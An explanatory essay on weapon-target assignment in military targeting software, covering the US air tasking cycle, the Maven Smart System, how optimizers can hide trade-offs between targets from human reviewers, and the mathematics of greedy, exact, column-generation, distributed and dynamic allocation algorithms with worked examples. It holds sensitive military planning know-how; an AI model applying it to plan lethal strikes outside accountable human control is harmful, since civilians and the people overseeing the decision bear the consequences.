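# Weapon-Target Assignment in Targeting Software: When Does Allocating Fire Become Planning?

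## What does it mean to assign weapons to targets?

Weapon-target assignment (WTA) is the problem of distributing limited weapons over a set of targets to get the best expected result, usually measured by the value of the targets destroyed. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and industrial decisions, work from the number of weapons of each type, the probability that each type will destroy each target, and the value of each target. Military staffs have long handled the same problem with meetings, spreadsheets and experience.

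Software now does part of that work. The Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir builds, is the US Defense Department's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that MSS generates targets, matches munitions with them and assesses the damage afterwards. Officials present such functions as help for a person who decides. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a March 2026 statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Although each function may well be narrow, together they do much to determine who is attacked, with what and in what order. This raises the question of whether automated prioritization and allocation already amount to planning with serious consequences.

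### From a possible target to a damage report

The joint air tasking cycle illustrates the steps well because the US military has written them down with deadlines. ("Joint" means that more than one service takes part.) The cycle turns a commander's guidance into one day of air missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the standard timetable, which has overlapping stages spread over the 72 hours before that day starts.

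| Stage | Hours before execution | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air Operations Directive |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Master Air Attack Plan, issued about 24 hours before execution |
| Order production and dissemination | 18 to 12 | Air Tasking Order, with special instructions and an airspace control order |
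| Execution | 0, then a 24-hour flying day | Missions flown |
| Assessment | During execution and after | Battle damage assessment |

The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) gives mostly physical reasons why a tasking order takes three days: ground crews have to prepare aircraft, aircrews have to plan, and the airfields may be far away. A headquarters therefore has about five orders in progress at once, with aircraft flying one while staff are still choosing the objectives of another.

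Detection often happens long before the countdown begins. Analysts draw on imagery, intercepted signals and field reports, and many targets come from files that predate the war. Vetting then tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and validation tests whether an attack would comply with the law of war and serve the commander's objectives. The validation questions in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* include one that becomes important later: what are the consequences of not attacking the target?

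These checks can fail. Defense One reports that a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had been built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that targeting had become too fast for the checks to keep up. That may be right, though the error was some ten years old and could have happened without haste. Either way, weaponeering and allocation offer little protection against such a mistake, since both take the list of valid targets as given.

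Prioritization puts the remaining targets in order. Land, sea, air and special operations commands nominate targets, and a team at the air operations center merges the nominations into one list for the joint force commander to approve. The list usually holds more targets than the force can strike, so staff draw a "cut line", an estimate of how far down the list the day's resources will reach. Targets above the line are not guaranteed to be attacked. Before staff can draw the line, the planners who will later build the attack plan must work out how many aim points the force can hit that day, so even in the manual process, available resources affect which targets make the list.

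Weaponeering means working out the type and number of weapons needed to achieve a desired level of damage to one target. The answer depends on the target's construction, the accuracy of delivery, the reliability of the weapon and the kind of damage the commander wants, such as making a building unusable for a week or destroying its contents. The output includes a probability of success. The U.S. Air Force treats this probability as a statistical average over many repetitions, which holds only for one weapon against one target under one set of conditions. It does not account for the chance that the aircraft fails to reach the target.

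In allocation, staff take all of these single-target answers and decide what the force can do about them together. They must spread a limited number of aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers over the missions and put the missions in sequence. The result is the Master Air Attack Plan, which is a plan in substance as well as in name. The joint definition, which the U.S. Air Force reproduces in a footnote, begins "A plan that contains key information", and the service itself prefers to describe the document as a "scheme of maneuver" for the day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco likewise separate the attack plan, "which is a plan", from the tasking order, which gives units specific instructions for carrying it out.

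So the officers who produce this document are planning, in the military's own terms. But a program that computes the weapon-target pairs inside it may not be, because a Master Air Attack Plan also covers refuelling, escorts, electronic warfare and timing, and an assignment of weapons to targets includes none of these.

Approval comes at several points. The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the target list. The air component commander usually receives a briefing on the attack plan and decides whether to approve it. Military lawyers advise throughout, and the mission commander makes the last decision before execution. The first two approvals concern a whole list and a whole plan, in which the merits of any one target depend partly on what else is included.

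Battle damage assessment, the judgement of what a strike hit and how badly, follows execution. First reports often rest on a single source, and a judgement about a whole target system, such as an electricity network, can take weeks or months. When commanders cannot wait, U.S. Air Force doctrine permits an estimated assessment based on the weapon's known effectiveness instead of observation. The probability that justified choosing the weapon is then also used as provisional evidence that the choice worked. Doctrine treats this as generally acceptable except for high-priority targets.

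### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The 72-hour cycle handles deliberate targeting, which covers targets that staff know about early enough to schedule. The U.S. Air Force calls it "a planning process." Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late to schedule and scheduled targets whose status has changed. Doctrine warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, because a moving target can be on the schedule and a fixed one can become urgent overnight.

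Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force says aircraft can strike a target within minutes of receiving the information, and calls it a misperception that they need three or four days' notice. They can do this for only a few targets at a time, because commanders hold back a small number of aircraft for such tasks and must divert others from their missions when they need more.

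Some targets fit neither the deliberate nor the dynamic process well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one of them watched General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had just become priorities. There were too many for the dynamic process, and it was too late to add them to the deliberate one. The target list locks 36 hours before execution. Adding a target after that means pulling aircraft from their original missions and using other aircraft to fill the gaps, which leads to changes throughout the schedule.

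The two would most like to automate this work. They doubt that AI tools can reliably do weaponeering, which they think still needs experienced people, although the military already uses standard software to estimate weapon effects. They consider allocation "ideally suited" to such tools because parcel carriers such as FedEx and UPS solve similar scheduling problems every day. Under their proposal, software could produce an allocation in minutes, and with human review the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. They found no existing Air Force digital tool that appears to manage the whole air tasking cycle.

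The comparison with parcel delivery is fair as far as the mathematics of scheduling goes, but it is weaker at the cut line, where an air staff decides which targets to leave alone. A carrier must deliver to every customer and decides only when and by which van.

### One target at a time, or the whole force at once

Two kinds of weapon recommendation can look much the same on a screen. A per-target ranking lists the available weapons for one target from best to worst, regardless of other targets. A force-wide allocation sets all the weapon-target pairs together, so each choice depends on the others.

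In an invented example, a force has two weapons, A and B, with one shot each. Each target has a target value, a number the software uses to represent how much destroying it is worth. Each pairing of weapon and target has a kill probability, the estimated chance that one weapon of that type destroys that target.

| | Target 1 (value 10) | Target 2 (value 10) | Target 3 (value 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
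| Weapon A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weapon B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If we set target 3 aside for now, a per-target ranking correctly puts weapon A first for both target 1 and target 2, but there is only one A. If an officer works down the list and gives A to target 1, then B goes to target 2, and the expected value destroyed is 9 + 2 = 11. Swapping the weapons gives 8 + 8 = 16. Target 1 should get its second-best weapon because using B instead of A loses only 1 there, compared with 6 at target 2, and neither ranking shows that difference.

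Now target 3 appears. The best total becomes 24, with weapon B assigned to target 3 (15 points), weapon A back on target 1 (9 points), and nothing assigned to target 2. The next-best assignments score 23. If someone had entered the value of target 2 as 12 instead of 10, the best assignment would have sent A to target 2 and left target 1 alone, for a total of 24.6.

An objective function is the formula whose value an algorithm tries to maximize or minimize. In this example, the goal is to maximize the expected value destroyed. A solver is the program that searches for the assignment with the best objective value. A person can do this on paper for two weapons and three targets, but not for the hundreds of targets that are routine in the air tasking cycle.

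Allocation can also reopen steps that a staff may think it has finished. An estimate of harm to civilians, like a probability of success, applies to a particular weapon against a particular target. When target 3 arrived, target 1 went from weapon B to weapon A, so an estimate for B no longer applied. If the staff had reviewed target 1 only once, on its own, it would need to review it again.

The difference between the two kinds of recommendation therefore has large consequences, but public descriptions seldom specify which kind a fielded system makes. For example, the phrase "matches munitions with targets" could describe either.

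### What "hidden planning" means

Most of the software at issue is called a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information and recommends options while a person formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clean definition in the literature and instead list six functions, from taking in data to automating the steps that carry out a decision. Under any of these descriptions, the formal decision stays with a person, but what that person sees before deciding can vary.

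"Hidden planning" means choices about whom to attack, in what order and at whose expense that an optimization step makes without presenting them to reviewers as choices. In the example, the force did not attack target 2, but no one had judged that target 2 could wait. The solver left it out by comparing totals. A reviewer who receives the two recommended pairs sees two sensible strikes, each with a good reason behind it, and no mention of target 2.

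In the manual process, people do sometimes see that line. Because the force cannot strike everything, representatives of each command come to a meeting ready to justify their nominations, and disputes they cannot settle go to a higher level. Doctrine calls for a way to tell whoever nominated a target that it was not attacked. In dynamic targeting, U.S. Air Force planners may have to state the priority of a new target relative to the one the force would give up for it. An optimizer can make the same trade without any of these conversations.

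Planning is hidden in this sense when the trades between targets are not shown, even if the code is public, every recommended pair is on the screen, and nobody meant to conceal anything. Not every automated allocation qualifies, because a tool could list the displaced targets and ask a reviewer to accept or refuse each trade. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have something like this in mind when they ask for software that presents the options for a late change in an understandable way. How far that can go is uncertain. They want the tool because, they say, staff can work through the cascading changes by hand in the time available only in the simplest cases, but a reviewer would have trouble retracing the tool's answer for the same reason.

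## How is the assignment problem written down and solved?

Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, traces the standard model of weapon-target assignment to Alan Manne's 1958 article *A Target-Assignment Problem*. Most of the work since then concerns missile defence, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles, but an attacker can use the same formula. In today's notation:

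minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, with every xᵢⱼ a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | A weapon type and a target |
| Vⱼ | Value of target j |
| pᵢⱼ | Chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j |
| Wᵢ | Number of weapons of type i in stock |
| xᵢⱼ | Number of weapons of type i to send to target j, which the solver has to find |
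| Σⱼ | Add up over all targets |
| Πᵢ | Multiply together over all weapon types |

In the formula, 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that target j survives one weapon of type i, and raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that it survives all the weapons of that type. Multiplying these chances over the weapon types gives the target's chance of surviving the whole attack. Multiplying that by Vⱼ and adding up over the targets gives the expected value left standing. Since the total value of the targets is fixed, minimizing this number is the same as maximizing the expected value destroyed, which the examples below use. The model is static, meaning that the force commits all its weapons at once, before seeing what any of them hit.

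Multiplying the survival chances is correct only if the shots succeed or fail independently, an assumption that *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) states explicitly. Two independent shots with a kill probability of 0.5 destroy a target with probability 0.75. If both shots always hit or miss together, perhaps because they rely on the same coordinates, the probability stays at 0.5.

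The product also makes the problem nonlinear. If shots are fired at a target worth 10, each with kill probability 0.5, the first destroys an expected 5, the second adds 2.5 and the third 1.25. A shot's worth therefore depends on what else the force is firing at the same target. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) defines a submodular function as one for which adding an item to a large set never gains more than adding the same item to a smaller set within it.

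Checking every possible plan quickly becomes impractical as weapons and targets are added. Ten distinct weapons, each of which can go to one of ten targets or stay unused, allow 11¹⁰ assignments, or about 26 billion. A computer that checks a billion plans a second would finish in 26 seconds. With twenty weapons and twenty targets there are about 2.8 × 10²⁶ plans, and the same computer would need almost nine billion years. Kline cites a 2009 experiment by Johansson and Falkman in which an exhaustive search took 13 minutes for nine weapons and eight targets, and 43.7 minutes with one more target. If the weapons are identical, there are far fewer plans to check, because only the number sent to each target matters. Ten identical weapons and ten targets allow 184,756 plans.

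### Always taking the largest gain

Suppose a force has four identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and targets A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4. Each additional weapon assigned to a target adds half as much expected destroyed value as the one before.

| | 1st weapon | 2nd weapon | 3rd weapon | 4th weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A (value 10) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Target B (value 6) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
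| Target C (value 4) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The simplest algorithm assigns the next weapon to the target where it adds the most expected destroyed value, updates the gains, and repeats until the weapons run out. Operations researchers call this rule maximum marginal return. It is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate step and never revises it. In this example, the first weapon goes to A for a gain of 5, the second to B for 3, the third to A for 2.5 and the fourth to C for 2, for a total expected destroyed value of 12.5.

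An officer who works down a priority list, and wants to be 90 percent sure of destroying A before moving on to B, instead assigns all four weapons to A, because three would destroy it with a probability of only 0.875. That leaves none for B or C, and the expected value destroyed is 9.375, a quarter less.

That can be reasonable, because the formula counts averages. Under the greedy plan A survives one time in four, which may be unacceptable if the rest of the operation depends on destroying it. For such cases, Norkin adds a constraint that caps a target's chance of survival. With a cap of 10 percent on A, the model would also send all four weapons to A.

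Without such a cap, the greedy plan is the best one possible. Kline credits the proof to a 1959 article by den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling. The proof applies when all weapons have the same kill probability against a given target, though that probability may differ between targets. Under that condition, the table above lists every possible gain, and the choice of weapon doesn't change the entries. The best plan for four weapons takes the four largest gains. The greedy rule finds them because the gains in each row decrease from left to right, so it always reaches a larger gain before a smaller one in the same row.

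### Where greed fails

The rule can do badly when the weapons differ. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and the force has one weapon of each of two types.

| Kill probability | Target A (value 10) | Target B (value 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy method first assigns weapon 1 to A, which gives the largest gain, 9. Weapon 2 then adds only 0.8, whether it goes to A or B, for a total of 9.8. Assigning weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A gains 6.4 + 8 = 14.4.

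As with the weapon swap in the previous section, A gets its second-best weapon because the best one makes more difference against the other target. The right weapon for one target depends on all the other targets, but the greedy rule never revises an earlier assignment to account for them.

Diminishing returns limit how far a greedy plan can fall short of the optimum. Dutta and colleagues explain that greedy algorithms are guaranteed to reach a constant fraction of the optimum when the objective is submodular and adding an item never makes things worse. When each weapon can go to at most one target, the classical fraction is one half. The greedy plan here reaches 68 percent. A commander would probably not consider a plan good just because it is guaranteed to reach half the optimum.

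### What NP-completeness implies

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether any assignment brings the expected surviving value below a given level. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

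The theorem is about the worst case as problems grow, so we cannot use it to predict whether a particular problem with 80 weapons, or 8,000, will take long to solve. It does not apply to easy special cases such as identical weapons, and it does not rule out fast algorithms that come very close to the optimum.

Nithyanand, Toohill and Johnson (2014), in *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation*, qualify the result further. They describe the problem as "at least weakly" NP-complete, because as of 2014 nobody knew whether it stays hard when its numbers don't have very many digits. They also found a method that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of weapons if the number of targets is fixed. That condition removes much of the method's practical value. In the closely related problem that their paper mainly treats, the power rises with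 the number of places where objects can go.

Therefore, no known software is guaranteed to find the exact optimum for every input by a fixed deadline. Designers commonly either accept the best plan found when time runs out or simplify the problem until it becomes easy to solve.

### One weapon per target

The usual simplification allows each target at most one weapon. Then xᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1, and (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ equals 1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, as Norkin shows. The powers disappear, so each weapon-target pair has a fixed value. This is the standard assignment problem, also used to match workers to jobs, and the Hungarian method solves it exactly in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of weapons or targets.

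In the two-weapon example, the method first replaces each gain with the loss compared with that weapon's best target. It then subtracts the smallest loss in each column from every entry in that column.

| | Gain on A | Gain on B | Loss on A | Loss on B | A after column step | B after column step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 9 | 6.4 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapon 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.6 |

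The last step is to choose a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and one in each column. Assigning weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A meets this condition, so it is the optimal plan. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction before such a set appears.

This simplification prevents the force from assigning more than one weapon to an important target. In the example with four identical weapons, the force would destroy 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 and leave the fourth weapon unused, instead of destroying 12.5.

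Some models keep the linear form but let several weapons share a target. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) explains that practical systems for steering interceptors cannot solve assignment and guidance together in real time, so they score each interceptor-target pair and solve a linear program over the scores. Its version assigns each interceptor exactly one target but allows several to share one. Adding the scores then ignores diminishing returns. In the four-weapon example, every weapon would score 5 on A, so all four would be assigned there for a total of 20 points, though A is worth only 10. Also, if no other constraint links the interceptors, each is assigned its own highest-scoring target, so the force-wide allocation is the same as ranking targets separately for each weapon.

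### Straight lines and pruned branches

Another approach keeps the full problem but rewrites the formula using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If yⱼ is the sum of −xᵢⱼ ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) over the weapon types, then target j survives with probability e^(−yⱼ). Each weapon adds a fixed amount to yⱼ, about 0.69 for a kill probability of 0.5 and 2.3 for one of 0.9. According to *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003), Manne credited this step to George Dantzig, the inventor of the simplex method for linear programs.

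The curve e^(−y) is still nonlinear, so the next step replaces it with straight segments. Tangents to the curve lie below it, and chords between points on it lie above. With points at y = 0 and y = 0.69, a single weapon with a kill probability of 0.29 falls about halfway between them. The target's true chance of survival is 0.71, while the tangents give 0.67 and the chord gives 0.75. Norkin solves the problem once with each kind of segment to get lower and upper bounds on the true optimum, and adding segments can bring these bounds arbitrarily close together. Each version is a mixed-integer linear program, which off-the-shelf solvers handle well.

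The choice of formula can affect whether the software's answer is correct. Kline reports that BARON, a commercial solver that accepts nonlinear formulas directly, wrongly declared a plan optimal in roughly 21 percent of cases when given Manne's original formula. It was more reliable with a logarithmic version.

Solvers search the whole-number plans using branch and bound. The solver keeps the best complete plan found so far and splits the remaining possibilities by fixing one decision at a time. For each branch, it calculates an optimistic bound, a total that no plan in the branch can beat. If that bound is no better than the best plan's total, the solver discards the branch without searching it.

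In the two-weapon example, the solver can start with the greedy plan, worth 9.8. If weapon 1 goes to A, weapon 2 can add at most 0.8, so no plan in that branch exceeds 9.8 and the solver drops it. If weapon 1 stays unused, the total cannot exceed 8. The only remaining branch, with weapon 1 on B, contains the plan worth 14.4, which is therefore optimal.

A good bound is quick to compute and tight. Ahuja and colleagues tried one computed by assuming that every weapon is as good against each target as the best weapon in the stock. This makes all weapons identical, so the greedy rule solves the simplified problem exactly. For the two-weapon example, the bound is 15.4, not far above the true optimum of 14.4. The difference between the best plan found and the best bound is the optimality gap. If a solver stops early with a gap of 2 percent, its plan is at most 2 percent from the optimum, even when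 the optimum is unknown.

Ahuja and colleagues write that no earlier exact method could solve problems with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. In a 2003 working paper, which *Operations Research* published in 2007, they solved problems with up to 80 of each on a Pentium 4 computer. Target values ranged from 25 to 100 and kill probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. They used random data because real data are classified, so the run times may not carry over to real target lists.

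The ratio of weapons to targets affected solving time at least as much as the size of the problem. One of the tested algorithms proved its answer optimal in 0.06 seconds with 80 weapons and 160 targets, but with 80 of each, the only algorithm to finish took 58,477 seconds, or about 16 hours. When targets are plentiful, a good plan seldom sends two weapons to the same one, so the problem is close to the easy linear case, but it becomes hard when weapons start to share targets.

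Additional rules can slow a solver down far more. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, assigned interceptors from two launchers to incoming missiles. Their solver needed 2.4 seconds for 12 targets. They then forbade pairs of shots that would collide in flight or whose seekers might lock on to each other, and the same 12 targets took over eight hours. The solver found its final plan within 15 minutes and spent the rest of the time trying to prove that no better one existed. A user who stopped it after 15 minutes would have had the same plan, but could not have known that more time would not improve it.

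### Buying weapons in packages

The largest problems solved exactly use a formulation in which the solver chooses one package of weapons for each target, such as "weapon 2 alone on A" or "both weapons on A", instead of assigning each weapon separately. The solver can calculate each package's value in advance, including diminishing returns, so the plan's value is the sum of its packages' values and the problem is linear. However, the number of packages grows rapidly with the number of weapons. Lu and Chen (2021) enumerate them in *A new exact algorithm for the Weapon-Target Assignment problem*. Column generation, named for the column each package occupies in the solver's table, creates packages only when they might improve the plan.

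The solver begins with a few packages and finds the best combination of them, allowing fractions of a package for now. From this it derives a price for every weapon and every target, which is the amount the total would rise if the force had one more of that weapon or could attack that target with one more package. The solver then looks for a package worth more than the combined prices of everything it uses. If it finds one, it adds the package and repeats the process. If it finds none, no missing package could improve the result. *Branch-and-Price* describes this pricing step as either generating new columns (here, packages) or proving the linear solution optimal.

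In the two-weapon example, suppose the solver starts with the greedy plan, which puts weapon 1 on A (worth 9) and weapon 2 on B (worth 0.8). One valid set of prices is 9 for weapon 1, 0.8 for weapon 2 and 0 for each target. Weapon 2 on A is worth 8 but its price is only 0.8, so the solver adds that package. The best combination stays the same, but the prices change to 1.8 for weapon 1, 0.8 for weapon 2 and 7.2 for target A. Weapon 1 on B is worth 6.4 and its price is now only 1.8, so the solver adds that package too. The best combination is then worth 14.4, and no remaining package is worth more than its price.

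These prices matter for the question of hidden planning because they measure how much less is achieved against other targets when a weapon is assigned to one target. Software of this kind routinely calculates them, but a list of recommended pairs would not include them.

On larger problems the best combination often contains fractions. Suppose weapons 1 and 2 together suit target A, weapons 2 and 3 suit B, and weapons 1 and 3 suit C. Choosing half of each package uses every weapon exactly once, which satisfies the constraints but can't be carried out. Any two of the packages share a weapon, so a real plan can include only one of the three. The solver can add this limit as a constraint, called a clique cut, which rules out the fractional answer without excluding any real plan.

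Branch-price-and-cut combines these methods. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026) describes the steps for a routing problem, where the columns are routes instead of weapon packages. The algorithm builds a first feasible solution by search, generates columns until no more are worth adding, and adds cuts. It then compares the resulting bound with the best solution found so far, and either discards the branch or splits it in two.

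*A branch-and-price algorithm for a targeting problem* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2007) applied pricing and branching to a variant of weapon allocation. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) added clique cuts and efficient algorithms for the pricing step. The 2025 method scales to problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and it finds exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

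### Good plans without proof

When a proof of optimality would take too long or isn't needed, software can start from a reasonable plan and try to improve it. Kline's method forbids some of the weapon-target pairs that a greedy-style algorithm has chosen and runs the algorithm again. This would correct the plan in the two-weapon example. If weapon 1 is barred from A, assigning weapon 2 to A gives the largest gain, weapon 1 then goes to B, and the total is 14.4.

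Ahuja and colleagues start from a good plan, which they build by solving a series of network problems. They then improve it by exchanging targets in rings, where one weapon takes a second weapon's target, the second takes a third's, and so on, with up to eight targets in a ring. For 200 weapons and 200 targets, the result was within 0.0008 percent of the optimum after 1.1 seconds. They concluded that weapon-target assignment "is a well-solved problem". That was already a fair claim for random static problems without awkward side constraints.

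Metaheuristics are general methods for searches of this kind. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of plans, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes. Simulated annealing changes one plan at random and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck too early, but it does so less often as the search goes on. Tabu search temporarily forbids recent moves. Variable neighborhood search switches to a different kind of change when the current kind stops helping. *Weapon Target Assignment with Combinatorial Optimization Techniques* compares these four on large problems. All four came near the optimum, and simulated annealing and variable neighborhood search gave better plans than the other two.

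*Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs a relative of the genetic algorithm on a graphics processor, and describes weapon-target assignment as typically needing an answer within a few seconds. The algorithm minimizes the targets' survival and the number of weapons used at the same time. Such a method can give the user a range of plans to choose from, from those that use few weapons to those that use more and leave fewer targets surviving.

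Some shortcuts miss the optimum by more than a fraction of a percent. In *Eficiencia computacional vs. optimalidad en la asignación de arma-blanco*, the Chilean naval officer Carrasco Vidal compared a heuristic with a mixed-integer program and found a gap of 9.7 percent. The exact method took 137 times as long, and Carrasco Vidal considers the heuristic more practical for real-time decisions. That is reasonable for a ship under missile attack but less convincing for a plan that a staff prepares over three days.

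### Bidding without a central computer

All the methods so far assume that one computer has all the data. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, several agents, such as ships or drones, each have data only on their own weapons and the targets they can observe. They share the identity and value of each target, and they try to exchange as few messages as possible because radio signals can give away their positions.

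Each round has two phases. In the auction phase, every agent calculates how much the total would improve if it assigned or moved one of its weapons, and makes a ranked list of bids. In the consensus phase, the agents share their lists until every agent has all of them. Each agent then accepts the highest bid, strikes out every bid that conflicts with it, and repeats this with the remaining bids until none are left. Two bids conflict if they use the same weapon or affect the same target, including a target that a weapon would leave. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from bids without conflicts add up exactly, because the total has a separate term for each target and these bids affect different targets.

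In 100 random simulations with up to 30 targets, 15 agents and 10 weapons per agent, the algorithm beat two existing methods at every number of communication rounds, though one of those methods was at a disadvantage because it allows only one weapon per target. A second set of tests had at most five targets and nine weapons, so the true optimum could be found by checking every plan. The median result was almost the same as the optimum after one or two rounds. The results are reported in rounds rather than seconds because sending messages takes longer than the calculation.

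Individual results can be bad even when the median is good. In the two-weapon example, with one weapon per agent and no penalty for firing, the agents accept weapon 1 on A and then weapon 2 on B, for a total of 9.8. In the next round no agent can improve the total by moving a single weapon, so the bidding stops. The better plan requires the two weapons to swap targets, but the agents cannot bid for a swap.

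### What the record shows

| Method | Weapons and targets | Quality of the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (2009), cited by Kline | 9 and 8 | Optimal | 13 minutes |
| Branch and bound, Ahuja and colleagues | 80 and 80 | Optimal | About 16 hours |
| Ring exchanges, Ahuja and colleagues | 200 and 200 | Within 0.0008% | 1.1 seconds |
| Branch-and-adjust (2022) | Up to 1,500 and 1,000 | Within 2% | Up to 2 hours |
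| Branch-price-and-cut, Bertsimas and Paskov | Up to 10,000 and 10,000 | Exact method | Seconds for problems that once took hours |
| Distributed bidding, Mammadov and colleagues | Up to 150 and 30 | Near-optimal in small tests | 1 to 3 communication rounds |

Branch-and-adjust replaces the curve with straight segments that lie below it and corrects the approximation during the search. The rows in the table are not directly comparable, because the test problems differ and some of the progress is due to faster computers. Still, the trend is clear enough that finding a near-optimal static assignment for the hundreds of targets in an air tasking cycle is no longer a serious computing problem.

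Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's estimate that software could produce an allocation in minutes therefore looks sound for pairing weapons with targets. It is less certain for a whole air plan, because tankers, escorts and timing add links between missions. Shin and colleagues found that such links can make even a problem with 12 targets hard to solve.

Two plans can also have nearly equal totals and still be quite different. If we add a target D, worth 4, to the example with four identical weapons, the last weapon gains 2 on either C or D, so both plans are optimal. The formula doesn't determine which of the two targets the force should leave alone, and the answer may depend on the order in which someone entered the targets.

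## What changes when the software looks beyond the first round of fire?

In dynamic assignment, a force fires in rounds. It can hold some weapons back, see which targets survive, and decide again, whereas static assignment commits all the weapons at once.

A dynamic model has four parts. The state records which targets survive and which weapons remain. The decision is which weapons to fire now and at which targets. The observation is what the force then learns about the results. The last part is the next state, which depends on the decision and on chance, and the process repeats from there. Operations researchers call this a Markov decision process because what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the force got there.

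Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, give the value of a state in the simplest case, where the force fires one weapon at a time and always sees the result. Let S be the set of remaining weapons and T the set of surviving targets. With i now standing for a single weapon and the other symbols as in the static formula:

F(S, T) = the largest value, over every weapon i in S and target j in T, of

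pᵢⱼ × (Vⱼ + F(S − i, T − j)) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) × F(S − i, T)

F(S, T) is the most target value the force can expect to destroy from this point on. The first half covers a hit, which earns Vⱼ and removes both the weapon and the target. The second half covers a miss, which removes only the weapon. F is zero when no weapons or no targets remain, so a solver can use dynamic programming, starting from those states and working backwards.

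Glazebrook and Washburn give an example with two targets worth 1 each. Weapon 1 always destroys target 1 and destroys target 2 with probability 0.9. Weapon 2 destroys target 1 with probability 0.9 and can't harm target 2. The greedy rule fires weapon 1 at target 1, which leaves weapon 2 useless, for an expected total of 1. The best policy fires weapon 2 at target 1 first. If it hits, weapon 1 fires at target 2, and if it misses, weapon 1 fires at target 1. The expected total is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.81. The best static plan, which doesn't use the result of the first shot, already scores 1.8, so observing that result adds only 0.01.

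Working backwards is difficult because there are so many states. If each of n targets can be alive or dead, there are 2ⁿ sets of survivors, and for each set the solver has to compare every way of dividing the next round's shots. With 10 targets and 10 identical shots a round, there are 1,024 states and 92,378 ways to divide the first round's shots. With 30 of each, there are about a billion states and 6 × 10¹⁶ ways to divide the shots. Using different types of weapons adds more states, because each state must also record which weapons remain. One of Kline's problems had only eight weapons, four targets in the first round and two to four in the second, and it ran for four weeks without producing an answer. By comparison, Bertsimas and Paskov's exact method handles static problems with 10,000 weapons.

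### Looking between shots

The best-known dynamic policy is shoot-look-shoot, in which the force fires, observes, and fires again only at survivors. Suppose a weapon has a kill probability of 0.9 and the commander wants 0.99. The force can reach 0.99 by firing two weapons at once or by firing one and sending the second only after a miss. The second method uses 1.1 weapons on average instead of 2, as Glazebrook and Washburn point out.

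Weapons saved by checking the results of earlier shots can go to other targets. With three identical weapons, each with a kill probability of 0.5, and two targets worth 10 each, the best static plan sends two weapons to one target and one to the other, and the expected value destroyed is 12.5. If the force can check the result of each shot before firing the next, it never fires at a dead target, and the expected value rises to 13.75.

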